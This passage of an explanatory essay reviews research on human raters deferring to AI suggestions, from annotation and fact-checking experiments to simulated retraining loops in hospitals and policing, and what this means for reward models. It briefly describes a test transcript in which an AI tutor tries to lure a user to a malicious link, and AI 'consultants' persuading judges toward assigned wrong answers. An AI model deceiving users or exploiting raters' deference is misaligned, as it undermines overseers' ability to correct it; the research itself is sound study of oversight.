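Other projects have found such gains. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which inferred facts about speakers from what they write, annotators labelled each text before seeing a model's labels. The model's labels revealed some cases they had overlooked, such as an Italian remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian, which suggested that the speaker was vegetarian. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared ways of collecting preference labels by how much they raised a reward model's average benchmark score. The gain was 0.4 points when annotators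 saw only the conversation and the two answers. It was 3.2 points when they also had guidelines, notes on each pair, and access to search engines and strong language models, and 1.1 points with the guidelines and notes but not the tools. The tools therefore probably helped a good deal, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the language models from that of the search engines.

Some conformity may be useful when it helps a learning algorithm infer people's values correctly. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes interfaces that bring people's stated choices closer to the rule the algorithm assumes they follow, without changing what they value. But people using these interfaces adopt a general way of comparing options, whereas a rater who copies a model's suggested score only adopts a rating for one answer.

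An older study of grammar shows how researchers can tell whether a model's suggestions improve annotators' labels or only make them conform to the model. A parser is a program that works out how the words in a sentence depend on one another. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) compared three sets of labels that trained students produced for the same 360 sentences. For one set, a student labelled each sentence from scratch and another reviewed the result. For the other two, students corrected a parser's output, using the Turbo parser for one set and the RBG parser for the other. The researchers then graded both parsers against each set.

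| Reference labels | Turbo's accuracy | RBG's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Made from scratch | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Corrected from Turbo's output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| Corrected from RBG's output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The two parsers scored equally well against labels made from scratch. Each scored six or seven points higher against labels corrected from its own output, but only two or three points higher against labels corrected from the other parser's output. If correcting a parser's output had only made the labels more accurate, both parsers should have gained about equally on each corrected set. The difference suggests that annotators conformed to the labels they were shown. The smaller gain is ambiguous, because it could come from better labels or from mistakes that both parsers make.

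To settle that, other students compared the labels where they differed, without knowing where each came from. They preferred the version made from scratch 74% to 85% of the time when only one parser had produced the disputed label, but only 52% to 58% of the time when both had. So copying a single parser made the labels worse, while labels on which the parsers agreed were nearly as good as the students' own.

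Berzak and colleagues contrast this result with a 1993 study for the Penn Treebank, a large collection of grammatically labelled text, which found that correcting a program's output gave better labels than starting from scratch. In their study, a second person reviewed the labels made from scratch, which may explain the different result. If so, some of the apparent benefit of suggestions comes from comparing them with one annotator's unreviewed work.

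Schroeder and colleagues could apply the same test, since they collected labels from one group that had seen GPT-4's suggestions and another that had seen Llama's. But they compared each model only with the labels it had influenced, and the resulting scores are consistent with either explanation. GPT-4 and Llama matched each other at 0.62. If both groups of annotators had arrived at the same correct labels, and each model had matched those at 0.79 with independent mistakes, the two models would have matched each other at about $0.79 \times 0.79 = 0.62$. But then the majority labels from unaided annotators could have matched the correct labels at only about 0.6, well below either model.

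Grading GPT-4 against the labels that Llama had influenced, and Llama against those GPT-4 had influenced, would help decide between the two. Comparing the labels with an outside standard would also help. The community workers who wrote the New York label definitions also labelled quotations from the conversations. Where these quotations overlap with the 200 in the experiment, researchers could check whether the assisted or the unaided labels are closer to the workers' labels. A more direct test would include some deliberately wrong suggestions and compare how often assisted and unaided annotators gave those same wrong labels. Schroeder and colleagues had an unaided group but didn't include deliberately wrong suggestions. Beck and colleagues did include them, but without an unaided group for comparison.

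Even when a model's suggestions make annotators' labels more accurate, those labels are a poor test of the model. Suppose a model is right on 70% of items, and annotators working alone are right on 75%. When the annotators see the model's labels, they keep all the correct ones and fix half of the wrong ones, so 85% of the final labels are right. These are better training data than the annotators could have produced alone. But the model's labels also match 85% of the final labels, because every mistake the annotators missed counts as correct, so a test against them overstates the model's accuracy by 15 points.

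## Experiments in which raters use AI help to check AI answers

In the annotation studies, people labelled conversations, interviews and grammar. Overseers more often judge AI-written answers, and developers have tried giving them AI help with that too.

Written critiques were an early form of this help. In 2022, OpenAI found in experiments that model-written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries. Two years later, the company applied the idea to code in *LLM critics help catch LLM bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). It trained this critic by RLHF, so the critic learned to write the comments that raters preferred. According to Jain and colleagues, the critic did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than the critic alone. More thorough critiques also tended to contain more invented faults.

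A rater can often check an AI's criticism of code by looking at the line it refers to. If she doesn't, and the critic is trained on her approval, a false criticism that sounds right earns as much reward as a true one. To find out how often AI criticism misleads raters, researchers need to compare raters who had it with raters who didn't.

### What happens when raters see the verdict

Jain and colleagues made that comparison at Google DeepMind. Their AI fact-checker checked single sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given real users in late 2023 and early 2024. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations as evidence, explained how they bore on each claim, and gave a verdict of accurate or inaccurate, along with its confidence. The researchers could therefore show raters some of these parts and hide others.

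The experiment used ten separate groups of online workers, with about 72 people in each. One group checked sentences unaided, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output. Raters in one of the nine saw two outputs that argued for opposite verdicts, a simple form of debate. Instructions and on-screen labels warned everyone who had help that the AI could be wrong. Three trained fact-checkers per sentence provided the answer key.

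The table covers the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident. The 45% is not in the paper, but it follows from the other figures, given that the AI was right on 60.5% of these sentences.

| What raters saw | Accuracy on all 280 | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
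| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| All of that plus reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Two outputs arguing opposite sides | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

When raters saw the verdict, reasoning and evidence together, their accuracy rose by about 15 points where the AI was right and fell by 16 or 17 where it was wrong. The two effects nearly cancelled, and the small overall rise could be due to chance. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that the display had made little difference. If the AI had been right on fewer than about 53% of the sentences, the same gains and losses would have lowered overall accuracy.

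The unaided group makes it possible to estimate the deference weight $w$ separately for right and wrong verdicts. When the AI was right, raters improved as much as they would have by copying its verdict about half of the time. Some of that improvement must have come from the evidence, which helped even without a verdict. When the AI was wrong, raters missed about 27% of the answers they would otherwise have got right, which implies a $w$ of 0.27. So raters could tell right verdicts from wrong ones to some extent.

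Raters also did significantly worse on the AI's mistakes when they saw only its verdict and confidence. They did worse with the verdict alone too, though the drop was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that a bare verdict is safe. An approval predictor usually outputs only a number, which is closer to a bare verdict than to a full explanation.

Raters who saw only search results or a debate did about as well as the unaided group on both kinds of sentence. They may have ignored this help. The debate version showed twice as much text as any other, and the researchers hadn't trained the AI to argue both sides, so a better debate might have helped more. Quoted evidence without a verdict was the only version that helped where the AI was right and did no measurable harm where it was wrong.

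Raters took longer with every form of help than without it, so haste doesn't seem to explain the over-reliance. Paying for accuracy didn't remove it. In some groups, raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. Unaided raters offered the bonus were more accurate on the sentences the AI had got wrong than those who weren't (67% versus 61%). But raters offered the same bonus who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning still did much worse on those sentences than unaided raters.

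The effect of the help also changed over time. A later round drew on the same pool of workers, who by then had more practice. Their unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences was 74.1%, and the quoted evidence no longer made a difference. Showing everything, including the AI's confidence, now lowered accuracy to 70.0%. Raters would have got the same result by blindly copying the AI on about 30% of the sentences. Practice may not be the whole explanation, because those who kept coming back may have been better raters to begin with. Either way, a developer who tests a form of help on new raters can't assume it will suit experienced ones.

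### Sending each item to a person or to the AI

Jain and colleagues also used the AI's confidence to decide whether a person should judge a sentence. They ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence, threw out badly formatted results, and took the majority verdict of the rest. The AI's confidence was the share of runs that agreed with the majority, so it ranged from 50% to 100%. If it was above 62%, they used the AI's verdict. Otherwise, they used the majority vote of several human raters.

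This raised accuracy on all 1,918 sentences from the AI's 87.7% to 89.3% with unaided raters, and to 91.3% with raters who saw the quoted evidence. Some of that two-point difference probably came from experience, because people from earlier experiments could take part in the one that showed evidence. In the later round, the combined system scored 90.3% with unaided raters and 90.5% with raters who saw evidence. The researchers chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to test it, which probably inflates all of these results slightly.

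When raters work unaided, this arrangement avoids deference because they don't see the AI's verdicts, even though it selects the sentences they judge. However, an accuracy of 87.7% means the AI got about 236 sentences wrong, and only about 111 of those were among the 280 that went to people. Nobody checked the other 125 or so, because the AI was confident about them. If developers trained the next fact-checker on the combined system's labels, these mistakes would enter the training data as correct answers, with no human judgment to contradict them.

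### Help on the hardest questions

Fact-checking may be an unusually favourable case. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried routing and AI help on a much wider range of tasks. Participants answered questions about long stories and graduate-level science, looked up facts, and decided whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small model by the standards of late 2026, but it answered 69% of the test questions correctly, compared with 50% for the majority vote of online workers.

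Routing barely helped, with the best combination scoring 69.3% and the AI alone 68.9%, a difference of about four questions out of 952. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the AI's confidence was of little use in identifying them. On the transcripts, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. A developer who sends people only the items on which the AI is unsure would therefore miss many cases where it fails to spot deception.

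Xu and colleagues then took the questions on which the AI was least confident (122 in the test set) and showed new participants the AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. Human input is most needed on these questions, because a developer can often use the AI's answers to the others and lose little. A routing system sends people only the uncertain questions, so a person who repeats the AI's answers to them has no other chance to correct the AI.

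The suggestions raised participants' accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9% on the 46 questions the AI had got right, but only from 19.3% to 24.6% on the 76 it had got wrong, and this smaller rise could be due to chance.

Xu and colleagues call this overreliance, but their evidence for it is weaker than DeepMind's. When the AI was wrong, DeepMind's raters did worse than unaided raters, whereas Xu's participants did no worse. "Wrong" also appears to refer to the AI's most common answer, so the other answer on screen could still have been right. The gain was probably between 6 and 29 points where the AI was right, and between −2 and 13 where it was wrong, so the two gains could be similar. The researchers also let the unaided group consult AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively, so some "unaided" answers may also have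 drawn on AI advice.

The participants' choices give clearer evidence of deference. They adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the AI was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. On the questions the AI got wrong, participants who adopted a suggestion were correct 22% of the time, compared with 29% for those who rejected it, though the second group may have known more to begin with.

On 15 of the low-confidence questions, neither of the AI's suggestions was right, and the assisted majority got the answer wrong although the unaided majority had got it right. Some of these questions were tedious, such as working out a deeply nested logical expression, and a suggested answer let people skip the work. Suggestions helped more often on questions about long stories, because they pointed people to the passage they needed to reread. As in the experiments on the effort of checking, people used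 advice well when they could verify it easily. There were also signs of *anchoring*, in which the first answer people see influences the answer they give. On a few of the hardest reasoning and science questions, people missed the right answer when the AI had listed it second.

Xu and colleagues tried another form of help, in which the AI broke each question into smaller ones, people answered those it was unsure about, and the AI combined the results. This worked fairly well for looking up a chain of facts. But it failed on all 17 transcripts in the low-confidence test set, although a majority of unaided raters had judged nine of them correctly. In one transcript, an AI tutor discussed gardening with a user while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. The assisting AI broke the task into ten questions about topics such as weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. None was about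 whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so people had no opportunity to report that it was.

### Answering if you know, and deferring otherwise

In an earlier experiment with more encouraging results, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who discussed difficult questions with a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. They suggested that participants had succeeded partly by cross-examining the model. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and proposed the simpler explanation that participants answered a question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise took the model's.

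A person who defers to a model whenever she is unsure can score higher than either would alone, without evaluating any of the model's output. Suppose she knows 30% of the answers on a four-choice test and guesses the rest, while the model is right 60% of the time, whether or not she knows the answer. Alone, she scores 47.5%. If she takes the model's answer whenever she would have guessed, she scores 72%. Her advantage over the model comes entirely from questions that she can answer and it gets wrong, so it disappears once the model answers all of those correctly.

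The evidence that participants cross-examined the model is indirect. On the factual questions, participants who answered correctly had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who answered wrongly. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. One might expect the opposite if cross-examination had produced the gains, but people probably also ask more about questions they find hard, and they would get more of those wrong anyway. The pattern didn't appear on reading-comprehension questions, where people working with the model also beat the model alone. The published version, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), accordingly claims only that cross-examination likely contributed to the earlier results.

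In the feedback loop, a rater with this strategy has a deference weight of 0 on questions she can answer and 1 on the rest. Retraining would quickly correct the predictor on the questions she can answer, but never on the others. Her labels would still look like a careful judge's, because she sometimes overrules the model.

To rule out this strategy, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that participants were unlikely to be able to answer, about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In their first experiment, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, which had answered three of the four correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Participants knew it was usually but not always right. Their accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it. This was below the model's 75%, so on average they would have done better by copying it every time.

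Participants moved toward the model's answer less when it was wrong. In 72 conversations, they ended up with the right answer although the model had originally given the wrong one. In 20 of these, the model supported the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants caught it contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from its replies, or did both. Much of their success therefore depended on GPT-3.5's inconsistency. Raters wouldn't get this clue from a model that makes the same mistake every time, and they can't ask follow-up questions when all they have is a predicted score.

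Half the participants had first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made no difference to overall accuracy, but they did better than the others on the questions the model had got wrong. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. The result also differs from DeepMind's, where showing both sides didn't help raters on the questions the AI got wrong.

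### Research that made people more confident in wrong answers

In the second experiment, people had more time and could search the web. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants gave a first impression, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time.

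After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. So was a group who could earn $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this increased confidence to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. If an explanation contains three true claims and one important mistake, someone who checks the true claims may become more confident in the conclusion.

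Half of the participants also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. The lists had much the same purpose as the critiques in OpenAI's experiments, but they didn't help. In the first wave, participants with the lists did slightly worse than those without them. Experts judged only about 40% of the questions likely to point a non-expert in a useful direction, so better lists might have worked. Recchia and colleagues caution that they tested only a few simple methods, so their results are limited evidence about the promise of AI-assisted oversight more broadly.

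Another ten people researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answer. They averaged 73%, the same as participants who had the lists and a point below those who saw only the answer and explanation. But their scores varied more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 to 6. The best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment, and the worst two scored 58% and 50%. Always copying GPT-4's answer would have given a score of 75%, and most participants who saw its answers scored close to that.

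Ten people are too few to establish much. If the pattern is real, though, people who saw GPT-4's answers probably shared many of its mistakes, like the annotators who started from the same suggestions. A company buying labels might see no difference in quality between labels made with the model's help and labels made without it, but retraining on those made with help would correct fewer of the model's errors.

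### Assistants that have learned from the raters they advise

Like the experiments on wrong machine advice, these used an answer key to identify over-reliance. Jain and colleagues expect such keys to become harder to get as AI improves, and note that some questions, such as moral ones, may already lack a good key.

None of the assistants was trained on data from the people it advised, but DeepMind's fact-checker came closest. The researchers trained it on worked examples from a pool of skilled human fact-checkers, then trained a reward model on the same people's preferences between its outputs. For each sentence, the reward model scored the outputs that agreed with the AI's majority verdict, and raters saw the one with the highest score. Each explanation they saw was therefore the one the reward model predicted skilled fact-checkers would like best, even when the verdict it supported was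 wrong.

However, the raters who read these explanations were ordinary online workers. If the same group had done both jobs, the system would have picked the explanations that group was most likely to find convincing. None of the researchers retrained the assistant on the ratings it had influenced.

One earlier result suggests that a more convincing assistant could make over-reliance worse. Recchia and colleagues describe experiments by Khan and colleagues (2024) on *consultancy*, in which researchers assign a single AI an answer to argue for, whether or not it is correct. Judges agreed more often with stronger models, which made the judges less accurate. An assistant that has learned what its own raters find persuasive might have a similar effect even if it is no stronger in general.

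It is harder to tell a right forecast from a wrong one on questions of preference. Jain and colleagues describe human preferences as an area where people are more accurate than AI by definition. If a rater sees a forecast of 8 and enters 8, both she and the forecast are right by that standard. Only the rating she would have given without seeing the forecast could show otherwise.

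## Studies that run the loop for more than one round

No experiment described so far retrained a model on the judgments it had influenced. The few studies that go beyond one round are mostly simulations, and most concern hospitals or policing. The closest experiment with people tracked how an AI picked up a small human bias, then measured how the AI affected other people.

### A bias that passes through an AI and back

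*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In the main experiment, 50 people each saw 100 sets of 12 faces, for half a second per set, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

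The researchers then trained an image classifier on these 5,000 answers, and it judged new sets "more sad" 65% of the time. When trained on the correct answers instead, the same classifier was 96% accurate and almost unbiased, so the larger bias came from the human labels.

Those labels were noisy as well as biased, since people were right only 63% of the time. When a classifier can't tell which answer people will give, its best guess is whichever answer is more common. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training the classifier on random answers, 53% of them "more sad", after which it answered "more sad" every time. When they added the same slight bias to otherwise correct answers, the classifier's bias stayed at 3 points. An approve/reject screen exaggerates a slight bias among overseers in the same way. The effect should be largest on tasks where raters often disagree.

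Next, 50 new participants judged 150 sets alone and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then judged 300 more, and for each one they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer, and could change their own. They switched on 33% of the sets where the AI disagreed, compared with 4% in a separate test where people could reconsider without seeing anyone else's answer. That suggests a deference weight $w$ of about 0.3.

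Participants' first answers also changed, even though they gave them before seeing the AI's answer for that set. The share of "more sad" answers rose from 51% in the first block of trials to 61% in the last, close to the AI's 65%. This is a measurement of the drift in unaided judgment, which the mathematical models could only illustrate with an invented number.

Other groups did the same task with answers from people instead of the AI, or with a false label on the answers.

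| Source of the answers shown | What participants believed | Switched after a disagreement | "More sad", first to last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 33% | 51% to 61% |
| AI | A person | 17% | 51% to 55% |
| People | AI | 32% | 49% to 55% |
| People | A person | 11% | No significant change |

People switched mainly because they believed an AI had disagreed with them, whether or not it had. The drift depended on both the label and the answers. The human answers were less biased than the AI's, so people had less bias to learn from them. Because the label mattered, raters might defer less to a forecast labelled as their colleagues' likely opinion, though nobody has tested this with an approval predictor.

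A second task showed that the same learning can also make people more accurate. Participants estimated what percentage of a cloud of dots was moving to the right, and worked with three algorithms that the researchers had written. One was always correct, one overestimated by 25 points on average, and one was noisy. With the accurate algorithm, the average error in people's own estimates fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. With the biased one, their estimates rose by about 2 points. In longer follow-up experiments with 50 people each, the accurate algorithm cut the error by 3.6 points and the biased one raised estimates by 5 points.

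The accurate and biased algorithms influenced participants equally, but participants said that the accurate one had influenced them more. A company that asked its raters whether the forecasts were affecting their judgment could therefore get a misleading answer.

The 5-point shift is only a fifth of the algorithm's bias, compared with three-quarters in the face task. The two tasks differ in too many ways to say why. It is also unclear how long either effect lasts. People who judged faces on their own became less biased with practice, answering "more sad" 57% of the time in the first block and 52% in the later ones, so a bias learned from an AI might fade too.

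Glickman and Sharot did not train a second classifier on the answers that the first had influenced. The first classifier turned a 3-point bias into a 15-point one, so a second might well have been even more biased, but that is an extrapolation.

### Advice that strengthens or reverses a stereotype

*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) tested whether advice can also reverse a bias. In four experiments, 782 people looked at photographs of strangers and picked character traits that fitted their first impression. Working alone, they tended to choose stereotypically male traits for men and stereotypically female traits for women. They then judged new faces with recommendations that supposedly came from an AI.

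Recommendations that matched the stereotypes strengthened this tendency, and those that contradicted them reversed it. In the second of two experiments with unexplained recommendations, participants' choices showed 46% of the advice's bias when the advice reinforced stereotypes and 29% when it challenged them.

Allan and colleagues conclude that reinforcing advice spreads more effectively. Part of the difference may be arithmetic, because people's own bias adds to reinforcing advice and cancels some of the challenging advice. If participants had given both kinds a weight of about 0.38, the results would have been the same. But equal weighting would not explain why challenging advice met more resistance only for photographs of men.

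When GPT-3.5 wrote a short character description instead, the figures were 51% and 45%, and the gap was no longer statistically significant. Explanations seem to have helped mainly when the advice went against people's expectations. These experiments measured only advised judgments. The researchers fixed the advice beforehand and trained nothing on the choices, so they didn't close the loop either.

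### Hospital false alarms that come true

In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) ran the whole loop with real patient records and simulated doctors. The records covered 31,269 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital, about 10% of which ended in death. In the scenario, which is the self-fulfilling death forecast mentioned earlier, a doctor believes a false alarm and gives palliative care instead of treatment, so the patient dies and the records show a correct prediction.

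The simulation works as follows:

1. Train a model to predict death, and choose a cut-off at which it wrongly flags 20% of survivors.
2. Apply the model to a new batch of patients.
3. For each survivor it flags, change the recorded outcome to death with probability $\gamma$. Leave all other outcomes alone.
4. Retrain the model with the altered records, and reset the cut-off to give 20% false alarms on the data now available.
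5. Repeat with the next batch, and test each version on records that nobody has altered.

Here $\gamma$ is the doctor's trust in the model. It works like the deference weight, except that it applies only to false alarms.

With full trust ($\gamma = 1$), the false-alarm rate on the unaltered records kept rising over successive updates. Resetting the cut-off did not stop this, because earlier false alarms appeared as real deaths in the altered records.

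The *AUC* (area under the curve), a common measure of accuracy, did not reveal the problem. It is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two survivors score 0.20 and 0.45, two patients who died score 0.60 and 0.90, and the cut-off for an alarm is 0.50. The AUC is 1 and there are no false alarms. If retraining adds 0.10 to every score, the second survivor rises to 0.55 and triggers a false alarm, but the AUC is still 1 because the order of the scores is unchanged.

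In a similar case, a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, produced many more false alarms over about 50 updates while its AUC, which measures only how well it ranks cases, stayed flat. The usual test of a reward model also measures only ranking, so it would miss the same fault in a system that releases every answer above a fixed score.

The AUC did fall for random forests, which combine many decision trees. Adam and colleagues compared three of them on records running up to 2019. The first was trained on the first two years of records and never updated. The second, retrained on unaltered records, did much better than the first. The third, retrained on records that its own predictions had altered, did worse than the first. A hospital would therefore have done better to leave its model unchanged than to update it on the altered records.

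Models retrained on only the latest year of data were among the worst, and models retrained on all past data held up best. In the linear model of the loop, keeping old labels slowed the correction because the error came from those labels. But in this study, the oldest labels were the only ones the model could not have influenced. So whether developers should keep old data depends on whether people labeled it before they began to see forecasts.

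### Partial trust and suspect labels

Adam and colleagues also tried trust levels between 0.5 and 0.9, meaning that the doctor followed the model 50% to 90% of the time and otherwise used her own judgment. Lower trust considerably slowed the growth of false alarms. Varying the doctor's own false-alarm rate between 1% and 20% made little difference, so even a fairly fallible doctor helped by not always following the model.

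A more realistic doctor might trust the model less as its mistakes become apparent. The researchers represented this with

$$\gamma_t = 1 - \text{FPR}_{t-1}$$

where FPR is the model's false-positive rate, the share of survivors it wrongly flags. If it flags 20% of them, trust is 0.8 in the next round. They calculated this rate on the original training records, since the newer ones were contaminated.

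Adjustable trust failed with the random forest but slowed the growth of false alarms with XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence so that each corrects the errors of earlier ones. The random forest's cut-off had to rise quickly to keep false alarms at 20% on the growing, contaminated data. At the higher cut-off, it flagged fewer of the survivors in the original records, so it seemed to be improving and the simulated doctor trusted it more. XGBoost's cut-off barely moved, so its growing errors showed up in its results on the original records and trust fell. Overseers who adjust their trust this way need to see the model's errors on current cases, because its results on an old test set can improve while the model gets worse.

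If developers can't prevent contamination, they might at least discard the labels most likely to be wrong. Adam and colleagues compared three ways of doing this with an ideal version that removed exactly the false labels:

- Dropping every new patient whom the model had flagged came closest to the ideal.
- Dropping a random selection of recorded deaths, enough to bring the death rate back to its earlier level, worked nearly as well.
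- Dropping the flagged patients about whom the model was least confident did worse than dropping deaths at random.

The last method, which sounds the most sensible, relies on the confidence of the model whose errors the developers are trying to remove, and assumes that this confidence was accurate to begin with. The crude first method discards real deaths along with false ones, so the model gets few new examples of what it is supposed to detect. On these records, the first method raised the AUC even without a feedback loop, so its advantage may not carry over to other data.

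### Correct warnings that look like mistakes

A model's correct predictions can also damage the data used to retrain it. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated this in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), using the records of about 130,000 patients from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York and the Boston hospital. When a model correctly warns that a patient is likely to die, doctors may act and save her. Her record then combines the signs of a dying patient with the outcome "survived", and the next model learns to underestimate the danger of those signs.

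The researchers set a death-prediction model to catch 90% of deaths. In the mildest case, where doctors saved 5% of the patients it correctly flagged, the model's specificity (the share of survivors it left unflagged) fell from 44% to 27% after one retraining. Averaged over all retrainings, specificity was 60% when the warnings had no effect, 48% when doctors saved 5% of these patients, and 41% when they saved half. Most of the drop therefore occurred even when doctors seldom acted on the warnings or seldom succeeded.

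Using one model also contaminated the training data for others. When doctors used a model to prevent kidney injury, they also prevented some later deaths, and a new model for predicting death learned from the altered records. Its specificity was 54% when half of the kidney warnings succeeded, compared with 63% when none did. Preference data could carry errors between models in the same way, since a company may reuse old ratings to train a new predictor.

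Removing the patients whose warnings doctors had acted on helped only partly, as did identifying those patients to the model. Neither remedy restored the retrained model's specificity. In the published version, *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), Vaid and colleagues conclude that no updating method works in every case and that hospitals may have to record when staff use a model. Colacci (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, also suggests removing outcomes that a model may have influenced. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, analyse repeated updating mathematically and show that actual performance can get worse even while the methods for fitting the model improve.

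Vaid and colleagues criticise earlier work on such loops for assuming that doctors rigidly follow wrong predictions. This is true of the full-trust case in Adam and colleagues' simulation, but not of their tests with partial trust. The two simulations also describe different problems. The tax rater who copies an 8 resembles the doctor who believes a false alarm. In a counterpart to the Mount Sinai case, a predictor would correctly warn that a reply breaks a safety rule, an editor would fix the reply, and a rater would approve the fixed version. If the company stored that approval with the original reply, the predictor would be trained to treat its correct warning as a mistake.

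### Police patrols and the crime they find

In policing, a model can influence its own data by deciding where police look for crime. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain this with an urn of coloured balls. A city has two districts, red and black, and one police officer. The mix of red and black balls in the urn represents the model's estimate of where crime happens. Each day someone draws a ball, puts it back, and sends the officer to the district of that colour. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

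If the districts have equal crime rates, the mix settles at a random proportion that depends on the starting balls, not reliably at the equal split that would match the rates. If a visit finds crime 10% of the time in one district and 11% in the other, the model eventually sends the officer only to the second, because each crime recorded there makes another visit there more likely.

Ensign and colleagues repeated the exercise with estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. Assigning officers to two districts in proportion to crime would have put 57% of them in the district with more crime, but the urn model eventually assigned all of them there.

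Crime reports from residents can reduce the error because they don't depend on where the officer is sent. In the example with rates of 10% and 11%, the second district should get 52% of the patrols. By Ensign and colleagues' formula, it gets 54% if reports and police discoveries count equally, and 62% if reports have a tenth of the total weight. Even a small independent source therefore prevents the extreme result, though some error remains. This assumes that residents' reports reflect true crime rates, which the researchers consider doubtful in practice.

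Their correction is to discard discoveries according to how often the police look. If officers spend 90% of their days in the first district, the model ignores 90% of the crimes they find there and 10% of those they find in the second. For true crime rates $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, the rates at which crimes enter the data are then

$$0.9 \times \lambda_1 \times 0.1 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.1 \times \lambda_2 \times 0.9$$

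Both are 0.09 times the true rate, so the districts can be compared fairly again. If the districts have equal crime, the correction here discards 82% of discoveries. In simulations, the corrected urn settled near the right proportions. The correction also worked on PredPol, a commercial policing program, without changing its internal workings, although the predictions remained noisy.

For approval predictors, this correction addresses only part of the problem. Developers could use it if a predictor influences which answers people review, as when an AI fact-checker sends them only the sentences it is unsure about. Every kind of answer would still need some chance of review, because weighting cannot replace missing judgments. The correction also would not stop raters from copying the predictor's forecast on the answers they do review.

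### Why these loops run away

In the linear model of the loop, overseers eventually correct the forecast if they give it any fixed weight below 1. The hospital and policing simulations violate the conditions for that result in several ways.

In Adam and colleagues' simulation, errors can add deaths to the data but not remove them. A false alarm can cause a survivor to be recorded as a death, but a patient who dies is never recorded as a survivor, even if the model missed the death. In the linear model, by contrast, an overseer's own view pulls a high forecast down and a low forecast up.

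The yes/no labels make this worse. Suppose that 10% of one kind of patient die, that the model flags any kind whose recorded death rate is above 50%, and that $\gamma$ is 0.5. If bad luck gets these patients flagged once, their recorded death rate in the next batch is the 10% who die anyway plus half of the other 90%, or 55%, so the model keeps flagging them. This is the formula for approve/reject verdicts with $\gamma$ in place of $w$, except that only one of the two verdicts perpetuates itself. Other kinds of patient can be flagged through bad luck in later rounds and stay flagged too, so false alarms accumulate. At $\gamma = 0.4$, the recorded rate would be 46%, and the model would drop the flag.

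Full trust also removes any independent information about the patients the model flags, because each has a recorded death. Hardt's proof that retraining recovers the right answer requires part of every label to be independent of the model. The urn without residents' reports has a similar gap, because districts the officer doesn't visit produce no data.

In the Mount Sinai simulation, losses levelled off after two or three retrainings, probably because doctors changed a fixed share of the correctly flagged cases each time. The number of real deaths therefore limited the number of wrong labels. In Adam and colleagues' version, by contrast, each new false alarm could create another wrong label, which led to more false alarms.

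An approval predictor could resemble either case, depending on how it is used. The linear model is a reasonable guide if raters see a score out of ten and move part of the way toward it. The loop is much closer to the hospital false alarms if a safety filter flags replies as harmful and reviewers see only the flagged replies and usually confirm the flag.

### The experiment nobody has run

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to run the full loop, in which human raters see a reward model's forecasts, researchers retrain the model on the resulting ratings, and raters then see the new forecasts as they judge again. The closest studies, including one from 2024, each leave out a step.

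Some studies replace the people with simulated ones. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) models a population that learns from a language model while the model learns from it, and finds that this feedback, combined with too much trust, can entrench false beliefs. The paper also examines WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and finds that users' ideas lost some diversity when new model versions came out. It concludes that this evidence only partly supports the hypothesis.

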